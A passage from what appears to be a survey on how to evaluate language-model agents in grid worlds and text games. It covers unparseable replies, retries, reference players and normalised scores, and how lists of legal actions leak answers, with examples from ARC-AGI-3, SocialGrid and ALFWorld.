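The overall rate correctly describes how the model and harness performed together. The 53.3% figure is the most likely to mislead, because interrupted episodes are rarely a random sample. Each extra move is another chance for a reply to fail, so long puzzles are interrupted more often than short ones.

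The effect can be large when a player always solves ten-move boards and never solves fifty-move boards, though it uses all fifty moves on them. If it has the same 5% error rate and plays 50 boards of each kind, on average about 30 of the short episodes and 4 of the long ones finish without an unparseable reply. Its success rate among these is about 89%, although it can solve only half the boards. The bounds of 30% to 96% are very wide but include the true value of 50%.

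Bounds also show when a ranking is unreliable. If a second model solves 50 episodes, fails 48 and loses 2 to unparseable replies, its range is 50% to 52%. It has the higher overall score, but the first model might be the better planner. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to both ranges.

Under a retry or fallback rule, episodes continue after a bad reply, so none are interrupted. A researcher can still get bounds on the score by treating the result of every episode in which the harness supplied a move as unknown. This isn't necessary for successful retries if the model produced the final move itself, though the number of retries is worth reporting.

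### Parsing saved replies again

The easiest remedy is to keep the model's original replies and run a more lenient parser over them. Because the text stays the same, any change in the score comes from the parser. Beger and colleagues did something similar when they rescored Claude Sonnet 4's grids. Berriche and colleagues found a far larger effect on a cybersecurity benchmark that reports several scores for the same replies. A small specialised model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

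A lenient parser can also find answers that aren't there. On another benchmark, a setting limited GPT-5.4 to five tokens per answer, below the minimum that the hosting service accepted. Every request failed, but the model still scored 0.3%, because letters in the error messages happened to match the right options. With a limit of 16 tokens it scored 81.4%.

A parser cannot recover an answer that the reply does not contain. In that example, the saved replies contained no answers, so Berriche and colleagues had to generate new replies. Qwen3.6's replies also lacked answers on a test that cut off each reply at the first line break, which came during the model's reasoning. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

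Games add another difficulty because each move changes the board. If the harness skipped the model's third move because it couldn't parse the reply, and the new parser reads that reply as "down", the model's later replies were still responses to a board where "down" was never played. Re-parsing can then show that formatting caused the failure, but not how the episode would have ended.

To find out how a failed reply affected the score, a researcher has to restore the board to its state before that reply, enter the recovered move and let the agent play on. Liao and Liang use this method, though they replace poor moves instead of unreadable ones. They replay an episode's earlier actions, change one move and run the rest several times.

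Two of Liao and Liang's findings apply here. First, the original move often works on a rerun. In a customer-service test, it succeeded in half of a small model's reruns from conversations that had failed. The recovered move therefore needs to be compared with reruns under the original rule, or lucky successes will be counted as improvements. Second, the same agent should finish the episode. In household tasks, repairs for a 7-billion-parameter model added 0.25 less to its success probability when they were chosen by having a 14-billion-parameter model finish the episodes than when they were chosen using the smaller model's own runs.

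### Constraining the output

Designers can also prevent unparseable replies through constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that would break the required format. Eight of the twelve leading entries in *MINDGAMES* controlled their output, whether by constrained decoding, by checking the format or by separating private reasoning from public replies. This does not prove that the controls caused their success, because the teams differed in many other ways and the other four did well without them.

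A correctly formatted move can still be illegal. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, had two very small models play Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, and tried blocking any move that had already failed. Exact repeats nearly disappeared, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79%, because the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another.

The main worry about constraints is that they may interfere with reasoning, because a model allowed to output only the move cannot first work through the problem in writing. The audit by Berriche and colleagues includes a similar comparison on multiple-choice questions. They either let the model write a reply and extracted the answer, or skipped the reply and took the option the model gave the highest probability. Without a written reply, Qwen3.6's score fell from 85.9% to 59.2%, while Gemma-4's rose from 45.7% to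 86.6%. Qwen3.6 probably lost the benefit of its reasoning, and Gemma-4 probably gained because the parser could no longer miss its answers.

Schmied and colleagues found that written reasoning mattered a great deal in a task where the model had to find the best of ten buttons by trial and error. A 2-billion-parameter model trained without written reasoning barely matched the untrained model with it. Their harness lets the model write anything, as long as the reply contains `ACTION=` followed by its choice.

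These results suggest that constraining the whole reply can be harmful, but they provide little evidence about constraining only the last line. A direct test would let the model reason freely, save that reasoning, and compare free and constrained versions of the last line. Until someone runs this test on grid worlds, constraining only the move looks like the safer design.

### Telling the model what went wrong

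Most harnesses that ask again also keep the failed move and an error message in the transcript. This seems obviously helpful, but a language model tends to repeat text that it has just seen, and the record contains the very move it should avoid. Gumaan measured the effect as

G = log p(failed move before the record) − log p(failed move after the record).

A positive G means that the record made the model less likely to repeat the move, and a negative G means that it backfired.

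Gumaan tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The failed moves were mostly altered versions of correct ones, so that every model faced the same mistakes. G averaged −1.38 per token, which for a one-token move is about a fourfold increase in probability. When the models always chose their most likely next token, they played the failed move in 23% of cases after the record, compared with 12% before it.

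The wording of the error message made almost no difference. A neutral "Move received." raised the failed move's probability nearly as much as the error did, so the increase came from having the move in the transcript. The effect also varied widely across models. Four of the eight clearly became more likely to repeat the move, while Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to.

The result depends on how likely the model was to choose the move already. For moves the model had given a probability below 1%, repetition rose from 0% to 22%. For moves above 30%, it fell from 91% to 38%. The second group is more relevant because in real play a model mostly makes moves it favours. On mistakes that these small models themselves favoured, the record cut immediate repetition from 66% to 32%, so the error message helps but does not eliminate the problem.

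Gumaan also let two of the models play whole games. With the usual record, 72% of failed moves exactly repeated an earlier failed move. Adding "do not repeat" to the instructions made little difference (71%). Deleting the failed attempt and asking again from the clean transcript was worst, with 94% repeated. The models always chose their most likely next token, so the same prompt produced the same move.

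In this situation, the 97.5% from the worked example falls sharply. A retry can help only if something changes between attempts. Liao and Liang's harness samples each reply with some randomness, so a second attempt can differ from the first even on the same board.

The free-play figures come from eight games per condition with two very weak players, and most of the failures were illegal moves, not unparseable text. Stronger models may use error messages much better, since those in Wang and colleagues' visual tasks did worse without written feedback. A designer can easily check how well the tested model uses them by counting how often it repeats a rejected reply word for word.

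### Listing the legal actions

The last remedy is an admissible-action list, which helps with illegal moves as well as notation. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma2 2B, a small Google model, at tic-tac-toe. Against a random opponent, its average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0, so the model went from losing almost every game to breaking even. Schmied and colleagues call the list of legal actions essential to this performance.

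It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from better play. The training penalised invalid replies, which the harness replaced with random moves, so some of the gain may come from the model playing more of its own moves. Counting invalid replies before and after training would separate the two effects.

The list also gives the model information it would otherwise have to work out. In tic-tac-toe it reveals little, because the empty squares are easy to see. On the example board it reveals more, because when the agent stands left of the door, the list includes "right" only if the agent has the key. This shows the model what the key is for, which is a problem if the test is meant to measure whether the model can work that out itself.

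## Random, scripted and oracle players as yardsticks

Even when every reply parses, a 60% success rate may be good on one set of boards and poor on another. Researchers can tell which by running reference players on the same boards. A random player shows how often luck alone succeeds, and a scripted player shows how often a fixed routine succeeds without planning. An oracle shows that a board can be solved and in how many moves.

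### Five players on the example board

| Player | Moves to reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Random, choosing among all four directions | 306 on average |
| Random, choosing only moves that change something | 158 on average |
| Wall follower, right hand on the wall | 20 |
| Wall follower, left hand on the wall | 10 |
| Breadth-first search | 10 |

The first random player loses a turn whenever it walks into a wall or tries the door without the key. It takes 48 moves on average to find the key and another 258 to reach the goal, because it keeps wandering back into the ring of corridors on the left. Only one solution has ten moves, so the player's chance of finishing in ten moves is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. With a limit of 1,000 moves, it would usually succeed.

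Published random players differ in which moves they choose from. The one in *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) picks only valid actions, while the one in Potapov's *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) can pick any direction and waste steps walking into walls. On the example board, skipping the useless moves roughly halves the average number of steps.

A wall follower moves with one hand always on the wall. The two in the table start facing right and treat the locked door as a wall until they have the key. The right-hand follower goes down and along the bottom, collects the key from below, and then makes almost a full lap before returning to the door. The left-hand follower happens to take the shortest route, so a model that solves this board in ten moves has not shown that it can plan. On a mirror image of the board, the two followers would swap results,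 so a test with both versions would be harder for either one.

Scripted players in published tests are often only slightly more elaborate. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* uses one for a game about changing a row of numbers. The script looks one move ahead and scores the result with rules that the researchers wrote using only the game's written instructions. The tested models are also told the rules in words, so missing information can't explain a model's loss to this script.

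Breadth-first search, the oracle in the table, works outward from the start. It lists every situation (position, key and door) the agent can be in after one move, then two, and so on, skipping any already listed. The fifth move adds three: the agent is above the key's cell with the key, below it with the key, or below it without the key. The search counts the last two separately, even though the agent is in the same cell in both. It lists 28 situations within nine moves, none at the goal, and reaches the goal on move ten, so no shorter solution exists.

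Checking only the length of the oracle's solution can miss a small mistake in the oracle. A search that tracked only the agent's position would also report ten moves, but its route might run along the bottom and straight through the locked door. Replaying the solution in the simulator would expose the error.

### How much luck earns

In Potapov's mazes, the model is told the maze's size and its starting cell, and has to find a key, a treasure chest and the exit without seeing the map. On one group of 3×3 mazes, the random player succeeded in 24.3% of runs with a limit of 70 steps, but in only 4.5% with a limit of 35. MiniMax M2.7 scored 28% and 11% under the same limits. At 70 steps, the model did little better than chance, but without the random player for comparison, its 28% would look like modest skill.

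GPT-4o Mini scored below the random player in all seven groups of mazes at the larger limit. A random player rarely repeats the same mistake for long, so a lower score suggests that the model keeps repeating an error, such as walking into the same wall. On 5×4 mazes the random player scored 3.2%, and none of the four small models did better. Potapov concludes that language models build no reliable internal map. That may be too broad, because GPT-5.5 solved about 30% of these larger mazes and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%, although these figures come from only a few runs.

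Random play scores higher when there are few options to choose from. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) offers models whole actions such as "pick up the basketball" instead of single steps. In the easiest sorting task, GPT-4o succeeded in 48% of rounds and random play in 50%. In the easiest jigsaw task, the best model, GPT-5, scored 30% against 25% for random play. With 100 rounds, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

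The random player's score also changes with difficulty. In a maze task, random play scored 38% at the easiest level and 12% at the hardest, while GPT-5 fell from 97% to 11%. GPT-5 did no better than random play at the hardest level, so its score there gives no evidence of planning.

### Screening out lucky wins

Designers can also run a random player before any model plays and reject the levels it solves by luck. *ARC-AGI-3* does this on a large scale. Each of its 135 games is a series of levels on a 64×64 grid, starting with an easy tutorial. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move, or click on any cell.

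The ARC Prize Foundation first runs random play for up to 50,000 steps to check that no level is beaten by chance. It then extends the run to 1,000,000 steps, during which random play must not beat any level after the tutorial. It uses another million-step run over all levels to look for crashes and other bugs.

Random runs can only put a rough limit on the chance of a lucky win. If one attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps contain 10,000 attempts. Even if none succeeds, the true chance could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

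The foundation also has a more exact tool, a program that builds a graph in which each node is a distinct state of the game and each arrow is an action. Routes that lead to the same state are merged. A random player's chance of winning from one node is the average of its chances at the nodes its actions lead to, so a complete graph gives the exact chance of winning from the start. The state has to include any limit on lives or moves, because a random player with unlimited time would always solve the example board eventually. If the graph is too large to complete, the program can still calculate bounds on the chance of winning.

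The foundation allows random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts. A random player's chance of solving the first level of a game called ls20 is exactly 1 in 355, which is 28 times the limit. But this level is a tutorial, and the foundation accepts occasional lucky wins on tutorials because these levels exist to show the player how the game works. The 50,000-step check, described as covering every level, presumably makes the same exception.

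Some earlier games were much easier to beat by trial and error. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which reports on a competition with three public and three hidden games, concludes that some were too easy to beat by random search. The table shows four of the entries, scored with an early version of the benchmark's efficiency measure.

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
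| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen and prefers them | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the states it has seen and skips useless actions | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a special-purpose programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

A level can pass the 1-in-10,000 test and still be beaten by a player like StochasticGoose, because the test assumes that every action is equally likely. Running such a player on every level would be a stricter check.

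### Making brute force expensive

The table also shows what an efficiency score does. GuidedRandomAgent completed more than twice as many levels as Fluxonian but earned little more than a quarter of its score. In the full benchmark, the score for a completed level is the squared ratio of human actions (h) to the agent's (a), with a cap:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

The cap of 1.15 stops one exploit from dominating the average.

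Squaring the ratio makes brute force nearly worthless. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1% for the level, where the plain ratio would give it 10%. At a hundred times as many, it gets 0.01%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason at any length without penalty, but every experiment in the game adds to its total. If an agent built its own copy of the game and searched there by brute force, the search would add nothing to that total.

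Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5, so the tutorial is worth 1/15 of the total. An agent that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%, however fast it is.

The foundation considers the effect of its cut-off, at five times the human number of actions, negligible. An agent can lose at most 4% of a level's score this way, which is negligible beside a perfect score but not beside the 0.50% scored by Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the benchmark's release. Without the cut-off, an agent that finished only the tutorial of each five-level game, at six times the human number of actions, would have scored about 0.19%, almost exactly GPT-5.4's score. Later models score far higher, so the cut-off matters less for them.

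### Oracles that see more than the agent

An oracle is a fair upper bound only if the agent could in principle match it. Sandfuchs and colleagues use the whole map to calculate shortest routes of 26, 25 and 24 moves for their three maps, but their models see only a 5×5 window around themselves and the goal, plus anything they have already uncovered. In one map the route passes several dead-end bays that look promising from nearby, so even an excellent player may enter one.

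Suppose the agent on the example board sees only the cells next to it. At the start, right and down look equally good, but going right leads to a ten-move solution and going down to a twelve-move one. It can do no better than choose at random and average eleven moves. If researchers compared that average with the oracle's ten moves, they would blame bad planning for an extra move caused by missing information.

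Sandfuchs and colleagues could have measured this effect by running standard robot-navigation programs as scripted players. These programs plan on the known part of the map and replan as more appears. The researchers mention them but leave them out because they don't allow the models to use such tools. That ban doesn't prevent them from running the programs separately. The programs' route lengths would have shown how much of the gap comes from the hidden map.

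An oracle with information the player lacks can also mark good moves as mistakes. In Minesweeper, each opened cell shows how many mines surround it, and the player sometimes has to guess. Suppose the visible numbers imply a 20% risk for one cell and a 50% risk for another, but the first happens to hold a mine and the second doesn't. A sensible player opens the first cell and loses. An oracle that can read the mine positions opens the second, so grading against it would reward the worse decision.

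The same oracle would clear every board, even those that nobody can solve without guessing. Its perfect record proves that each board has a sequence of safe moves, but not that a player could work out those moves from the visible numbers. A designer could therefore be wrong to conclude that the boards are fair and that a good model should approach 100%.

*CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a "peek-free" Minesweeper solver, which works out the probability of a mine in each cell from the numbers already visible. The boards are 6×6 with 7 mines or 7×7 with 10. The researchers did not remove boards that require a guess, so the solver can hit a mine and fail. Claude Opus 4.6 cleared 64.6% of the smaller boards, and the natural ceiling for that figure is the solver's success rate rather than 100%.

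Hidden information still affects CAST's grades. CAST measures how good a position is by letting the solver finish the game on the actual board and counting its moves. The solver chooses moves without using the mine locations, but if a guess hits a mine, the position counts as lost, even if the guess had an 80% chance of being safe. Averaging over all mine layouts that fit the visible numbers would remove this luck.

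This difficulty does not arise in Sokoban or in Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way, because the player sees the whole board. CAST calculates N, the number of moves still needed, before and after each move, and grades the move by the difference. A move on a shortest route gets +1, a wasted move gets 0, and a harmful one gets a negative grade. On the example board, N starts at 10. Going right reduces it to 9 and earns +1, walking into a wall earns 0, and going down raises it to 11 and earns −1. The twelve-move solution makes only one mistake, going down on its first move. Every later move earns +1.

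This method also handles ties. If an agent returns to its starting cell with the key, the door is equally far in either direction, so "right" and "down" both earn +1. A grader that stored only one shortest route would mark one of these moves wrong. Arghal and colleagues compare their model's moves with an optimal policy found by A*, and any such comparison has to accept every shortest route.

Oracles can also be too weak. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a player with direct access to the simulator. This player sets an upper limit for predicting what happens next, but it plans with a breadth-first search that is not always optimal in these games, so the paper uses its planning results only as a point of reference. The ALFWorld expert that lost to a simple script is a similar case.

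### Normalised scores

Researchers often combine the reference players into one number,

(s − r) / (o − r)

where s is the model's score, r the random player's and o the oracle's. A result of 0 means no better than luck, and 1 means as good as the oracle. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of many different decision tasks, uses this formula to compare tasks with different difficulties and reward scales.

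Suppose a model solves 60% of boards, the oracle 100% and a random player 5%. The model has covered 55 of the 95 points between the random player and the oracle, or 58%. If a scripted player that solves 55% replaces the random player in the formula, the model has covered only 5 of 45 points, or 11%. The model therefore does much better than luck, but a fixed routine could account for most of its success.

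The formula is useful when the step limit changes. Halving the limit on the 3×3 mazes cut MiniMax's success rate from 28% to 11%, but its normalised score, with an oracle at 100%, went from about 5% to 7%. Most of the fall in success rate came from the loss of lucky wins, and the small rise in normalised score is well within chance.

A weak oracle inflates the model's score. If the oracle solved only 80% of the boards in the example above, the model's score would rise from 58% to 73% with no change in its play. *Agentick* allows scores above 1 because some of its oracles play less than optimally, for example when other characters move unpredictably. But its oracles can also call functions that find paths and look up objects, so on other tasks a model that works from the observation alone may be unable to score 1.

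A small gap between the random and oracle scores causes a different problem. If random play earns 50% and the oracle 55%, a difference of two points in the raw score becomes 40 points after normalising. Averages over many tasks can then depend mainly on the tasks that distinguish players least. Reporting the raw, random and oracle scores next to the normalised score lets readers see when this happens.

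### An oracle that helps the agent

Designers can let the model use an oracle instead of comparing the model with one. This can remove a confound when the test measures something other than navigation. In *SocialGrid*, Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a grid-world version of the party game *Among Us*. Crewmates walk through rooms to complete tasks, while hidden impostors sabotage the work and eliminate crewmates. Players periodically vote on whom to remove. A crewmate that can't find its way around will do badly even if it is good at spotting impostors.

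SocialGrid offers a planning oracle that, at full strength, uses A* to find the best next action and writes it into the prompt. In a test with seven crewmates and no impostors, the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, completed about half its tasks without the oracle and all of them with it. The other seven models also improved substantially, but none completed every task. When the best action is already in the prompt, a remaining failure is better evidence of whether the model follows advice than of whether it can plan. A script that always takes the suggested action would show how well the advice works by itself.

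Shindo and colleagues also report that even with help, most models scored below 0.5 on path efficiency, and they take this as a sign of poor navigation. Part of the result comes from the measure itself, which divides the shortest possible time for a task, counted from the agent's starting position, by all the steps since the game began. Each crewmate has three tasks, which take 3, 8 and 13 actions once it arrives. If every task is ten steps from the start and from the other tasks, a perfect player finishes them after 13, 31 and 54 steps. Its efficiencies are 1, 0.58 and 0.43, which average only 0.67, so the nominal maximum of 1 is also unreachable on this measure.

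With the oracle handling navigation, Shindo and colleagues tested social reasoning in games with five crewmates and two impostors. The crewmates' votes named an impostor 29.9% of the time, averaged over model pairings. A crewmate voting at random would be right 33% of the time, since two of the six other players are impostors. Detection also stayed near 33% on larger and smaller maps, with and without the oracle, which supports the conclusion that poor navigation does not explain the crewmates' failure to spot impostors.

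The comparison with chance is weak because it uses a fixed baseline of 33%, while the odds of a correct random vote change as players are removed. Random voting succeeds 40% of the time after one crewmate is eliminated and 50% after two, but 20% if an impostor is removed instead. Across all 64,184 votes, accuracy is 40% to 43%, depending on which of the paper's two figures one uses. This is above 33%, perhaps because long games contribute more votes and have fewer crewmates left. A fair baseline would use the chance of a correct random vote when each vote is cast.

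The oracle may also change the game it is meant to make fairer. The prompt gives the walking distance to each task, which reveals something about walls and doors the agent has not yet seen. It also gives the distance to the nearest player. If that includes players out of sight, a crewmate could use it to detect an approaching impostor, and an impostor could use it to tell that a victim is close.

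The impostors receive help too, including routes to any crewmates they can see. Shindo and colleagues found that this help gave the impostors an advantage, and impostors won about 93% of games in the main tournament. The oracle's advice may also affect the evidence that crewmates vote on. Crewmates mentioned "erratic" movement more often than any other reason, and an oracle that guides everyone efficiently could make impostors look less suspicious. Giving the oracle only to crewmates, and then only to impostors, would show how much of the result comes from the help.

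## When the list of possible actions gives the answer away

SocialGrid's designers deliberately put the best next action in the prompt. A harness can accidentally do something similar when it lists the currently possible actions. This list prevents many illegal moves, but a player can sometimes work out the answer from it without looking at the board.

### A door with two keys

This variant of the example board has two keys, `1` and `2`, and only one of them fits the door.

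```
#######
#A..#G#
#1#2#.#
#.#.#.#
#...D.#
#######
```

The agent can carry one key at a time, and entering the other key's cell swaps them. A fifth action, "open door", works from the cell to the left of the door, and trying the wrong key jams the door permanently. The prompt contains a clue about which key fits, to test whether the model can use it. A model that understands the clue needs 11 actions, whichever key fits, while one that ignores it and guesses succeeds half the time.

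Now suppose the harness lists the possible actions every turn, and "open door" appears only when the agent is next to the door with the right key. This script then solves the board every time:

```
down, down, down, right, right    (collects key 1)
if "open door" is not on the list:
    up, up, down, down            (swaps key 1 for key 2)
open door
right, right, up, up, up
```

The script has the route built in and never reads the clue. It takes 11 actions if key 1 fits and 15 if key 2 does. If the harness listed "open door" whenever the agent stood next to the door, whichever key it held, the script would always try key 1 and its success rate would fall from 100% to 50%.

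### Where the lists come from

Action lists were common in text adventures before language models played them. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduced Jericho, which lets programs play adventures written for human players, such as *Zork*. A vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. To find them, Jericho saves the game, tries a candidate command, checks whether the world has changed, and restores the save before trying the next.

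The list therefore gives the agent the results of experiments it has not carried out. On the two-key board, this procedure would try the agent's key in the door, check whether the door opened, and undo the attempt. Hausknecht and colleagues describe finding valid actions as one of the main difficulties for both people and programs. They call the list a "handicap" and ask researchers to report when they use it. In their tests, an agent that chose from the list earned 10.7% of the available points on average, while one that had to build its commands from templates earned 6.1%.

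The most detailed study of this leak uses ALFWorld, a household text game rather than a grid world. In the version created by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (*ALFWorld*, 2020), the player searches cabinets, tables and appliances for an object, may have to clean, heat or cool it, and then puts it somewhere. A command that fails gets the reply "Nothing happens." One set of 134 test games uses rooms that are not in the training games.

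Shridhar and colleagues' agent wrote its commands word by word, but many later agents choose from a list. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) both put the list in the prompt at every step. In one of Feng and colleagues' prompts, the agent is looking for a mug and has reached a dining table with seven objects on it. The observation names all seven, and the list repeats them with a "take" action for each. Because the list has no "take mug", an agent could tell from the list alone that it should look elsewhere.

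In a game that Feng and colleagues print in full, their trained model picks up an egg and opens the microwave. In its reasoning, the model wrongly writes that the egg is still on the countertop. It still makes the right move, and the reason it gives is that "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" is available. This is only one game, and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to why it chose a move. To find out whether agents depend on the list of possible actions, researchers have to change the list and see whether the agents play differently.

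### A script that reads one fact per stop

Chen and Chen did this with an evaluation method called LOOKOUT. It runs scripted players to find out how much observation the game requires, edits single inputs to see what an agent responds to, and runs complete games under altered conditions to see how much those responses matter.

The script, called Patrol, first counts where each kind of object lies in the training games. In a new game, it visits the most likely kinds of place first, opens anything closed, and checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it follows a fixed routine for that type of task. When the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol looks in cabinets 6 and 5, finds a bowl in cabinet 4, takes it, cleans it and puts it away in ten steps.

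One version of Patrol reads the fact from the observation and solves all 134 games set in new rooms, in 9.7 steps on average. Another ignores the observation, checks only whether the list of possible actions includes a "take" action for the object, and also solves all 134. The benchmark's own expert solves 90.3%.

The scripts do almost as well on the 140 test games set in familiar rooms, where the first version fails only two. In one of those failures, a ladle was on the dining table, which Patrol's search order put after 27 cabinets, and the script ran out of steps. This shows how much the method depends on objects being in their usual places. ALFWorld therefore has both a shortcut, because a fixed search order works in nearly every room, and a leak, because the list of possible actions reveals when to stop searching.

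Chen and Chen then added decoys to the list, so that at every stop it included an action for taking the object, whether or not the object was there. The share of games the list-reading script solved fell from 100% to 18.7%, while the observation-reading script still solved every game.

### Editing one input at a time

The scripts prove that the list contains enough information to win, but they don't show that trained agents use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) planted complete solutions in coding and app tasks and found that agents can ignore even an obvious leak.

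LOOKOUT's second instrument tests whether agents respond to the leak. Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved and edited them so that the correct next action changed. For example, they added the missing object to a place where the expert had moved on, or removed it from a place where the expert had picked it up. They made each edit to the observation alone, to the list alone, or to both. The agent's responsiveness to an edit is

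R = σ[π(A | edited) − π(A | original)]

where π(A) is the probability that the agent chooses action A, and σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. An agent that follows the edit completely scores 1, and an agent that ignores it scores 0.

Suppose the agent on the two-key board is at the door with the wrong key, and the model has a 5% chance of choosing "open door". A researcher adds "open door" to the list, and the chance rises to 85%, so R is 0.80. The researcher then restores the original list and changes the clue so that the agent's key is the right one. If the chance rises only to 15%, R is 0.10, and the model seems to be relying on the list.

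This measure has a weakness when the edit adds something only to the observation. ALFWorld agents are prompted to choose an action from the list, so an agent may notice the new object and still not take it, because "take" is not on the list. A low score for such an edit can therefore mean that the agent followed instructions, not that it failed to read the observation.

The strongest agent Chen and Chen tested was Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained with GiGPO, a method from Feng and colleagues. It scored 0.50 for edits to the observation, 0.25 for edits to the list and 0.69 for edits to both. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same method relied more on the list, scoring 0.24, 0.44 and 0.72 on the same three measures. Irrelevant edits, such as adding an unrelated object, changed the larger model's choices about as much as sampling it again did.

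### Complete games with blanks, decoys and silent failures

A response to a single edit may not affect the result of a whole game, so LOOKOUT also changes the conditions throughout a game. The table shows success rates on the 134 games in new rooms. PPO and GRPO are other methods of training by trial and reward. "Blank" removes the text of every observation but keeps the true list of possible actions. "Silent failures" gives each attempt to handle an object a 30% chance of doing nothing.

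| Agent | Normal | Blank | Decoys | Blank and decoys | Silent failures | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% | 64.9% |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% | 61.9% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| 1.5B, PPO | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% | 41.8% | 34.3% |
| 7B, no game training | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 10.4% | 3.0% |

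The strongest agent still solved 100 of the 134 games when every observation was blank and it had only the task, its last two actions and the list of possible actions. It solved 112 with the observations intact and decoys in the list, so it can play well from either the observations or the list. With blank observations and decoys together, it solved 32, not far above the 25 that the list-reading script solved with decoys.

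The decoys lowered the 7B agent's score by only eight percentage points. The drop should have been far larger if the agent had succeeded mainly by reading the object's location from the list, so its 91.8% is probably not much higher than it would be with a list that didn't reveal the location. But the normal score alone can't be used to tell this agent from one that reads only the list.

Other agents depend more heavily on the observations. The model trained with GRPO normally beats the one trained with PPO, but it does worse than the PPO model when observations are blank. The gap is only nine games, and on familiar rooms the two perform almost equally with blank observations, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

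An agent can also use the list to notice silent failures. After a failed attempt to take an egg, the observation reads "Nothing happens", and a careful player would try again. The strongest agent repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still won 87.3% of its games, because it discovered the problem later, when the next action it needed was missing from the list. The late discovery added 7.4 steps per game. The observation-reading script, which doesn't normally check whether its actions worked, solved only 33.6% of games with silent failures. When Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat any action answered with "Nothing happens", the script solved all of these games.

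The false hints named a place that did not hold the object. The strongest agent reasonably went there first in every game. But one wasted visit should rarely lose a game with a limit of 50 steps when the script needs only about ten. The agent's 26.9-point fall suggests that it has trouble resuming its search after a hint proves wrong. With a true hint, it solved 99.3% of games.

Chen and Chen also removed the list altogether, and every agent's success rate fell to zero. The agents may still have learned something else, because removing the list takes away the spelling of the commands as well as the leaked state. The 7B agent, for example, wrote "coffee table 1" for an object that the game calls "coffeetable 1", so its commands failed because of the extra space. Adding decoys to the list leaves the spelling in place.

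### Unfamiliar conditions

Chen and Chen tested six small open models, running each once per game with the prompt used in training. They note that agents trained without the list, or trained by imitating examples, may behave differently. The more serious limit is that decoys and silent failures never occur in the agents' training, so an agent may fail an altered game because it is unfamiliar, even if the agent reads its observations well under normal conditions.

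Chen and Chen propose, as the next step, a control experiment that could settle this, but they have not run it. Researchers would train an agent further on altered games and then test it on new ones. If it learned to cope with decoys and silent failures, the original agents had probably lacked experience. If it still failed after plenty of such training, a problem with perceiving the state would be more likely.

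The objection is much weaker against the successes. Unfamiliar blank observations would, if anything, lower an agent's score, so the 74.6% is good evidence that the list can provide most of what an agent needs to play the game. The low scores are harder to interpret, especially the 23.9% with both changes, where the agent lacked information and also faced two unfamiliar conditions.

### Playing with meaningless text

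This concern arose before language models were the usual players. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) trained a small neural network to play 12 Jericho games by choosing from the list of valid actions. They then replaced every observation and action with an arbitrary code, so that "move rug" became something like `0x3a04`. Most people would find the games unplayable in this form. The agent averaged 25% of the maximum score with codes and 21% with ordinary text.

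The agent trained and played on the same game, so it could memorise which codes led to points. Yao and colleagues argue that the list made this much easier by reducing an enormous number of possible commands to a handful. They also point out that the words on the list can reveal the state, since "unlock box" implies that there is a locked box. In another test, they left the actions readable but cut each observation down to the name of the location. The agent's best scores stayed nearly as high, at 35% of the maximum compared with 38%, but its final average fell to 12%. With only the list and the location, the agent could still find most of the points it had found before, but it could not collect them reliably.

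A follow-up by Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, qualified the earlier result obtained with codes. Their agent received both ordinary text and a code for the state of the game, and it averaged 36% on six games. Without the part that read the text, it averaged 21%. They suggest that the earlier agent had done well because it received separate codes for the observation, the inventory and the location, so similar situations still shared some codes. With a single code for the whole state, the agent has to learn each situation from scratch.

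The 134 test games take place in rooms that the agents had never seen, so memorising a game cannot explain the LOOKOUT results in the same way. The newer agents have instead learned a way of using the list that works in new rooms.

### Should agents get the list at all?

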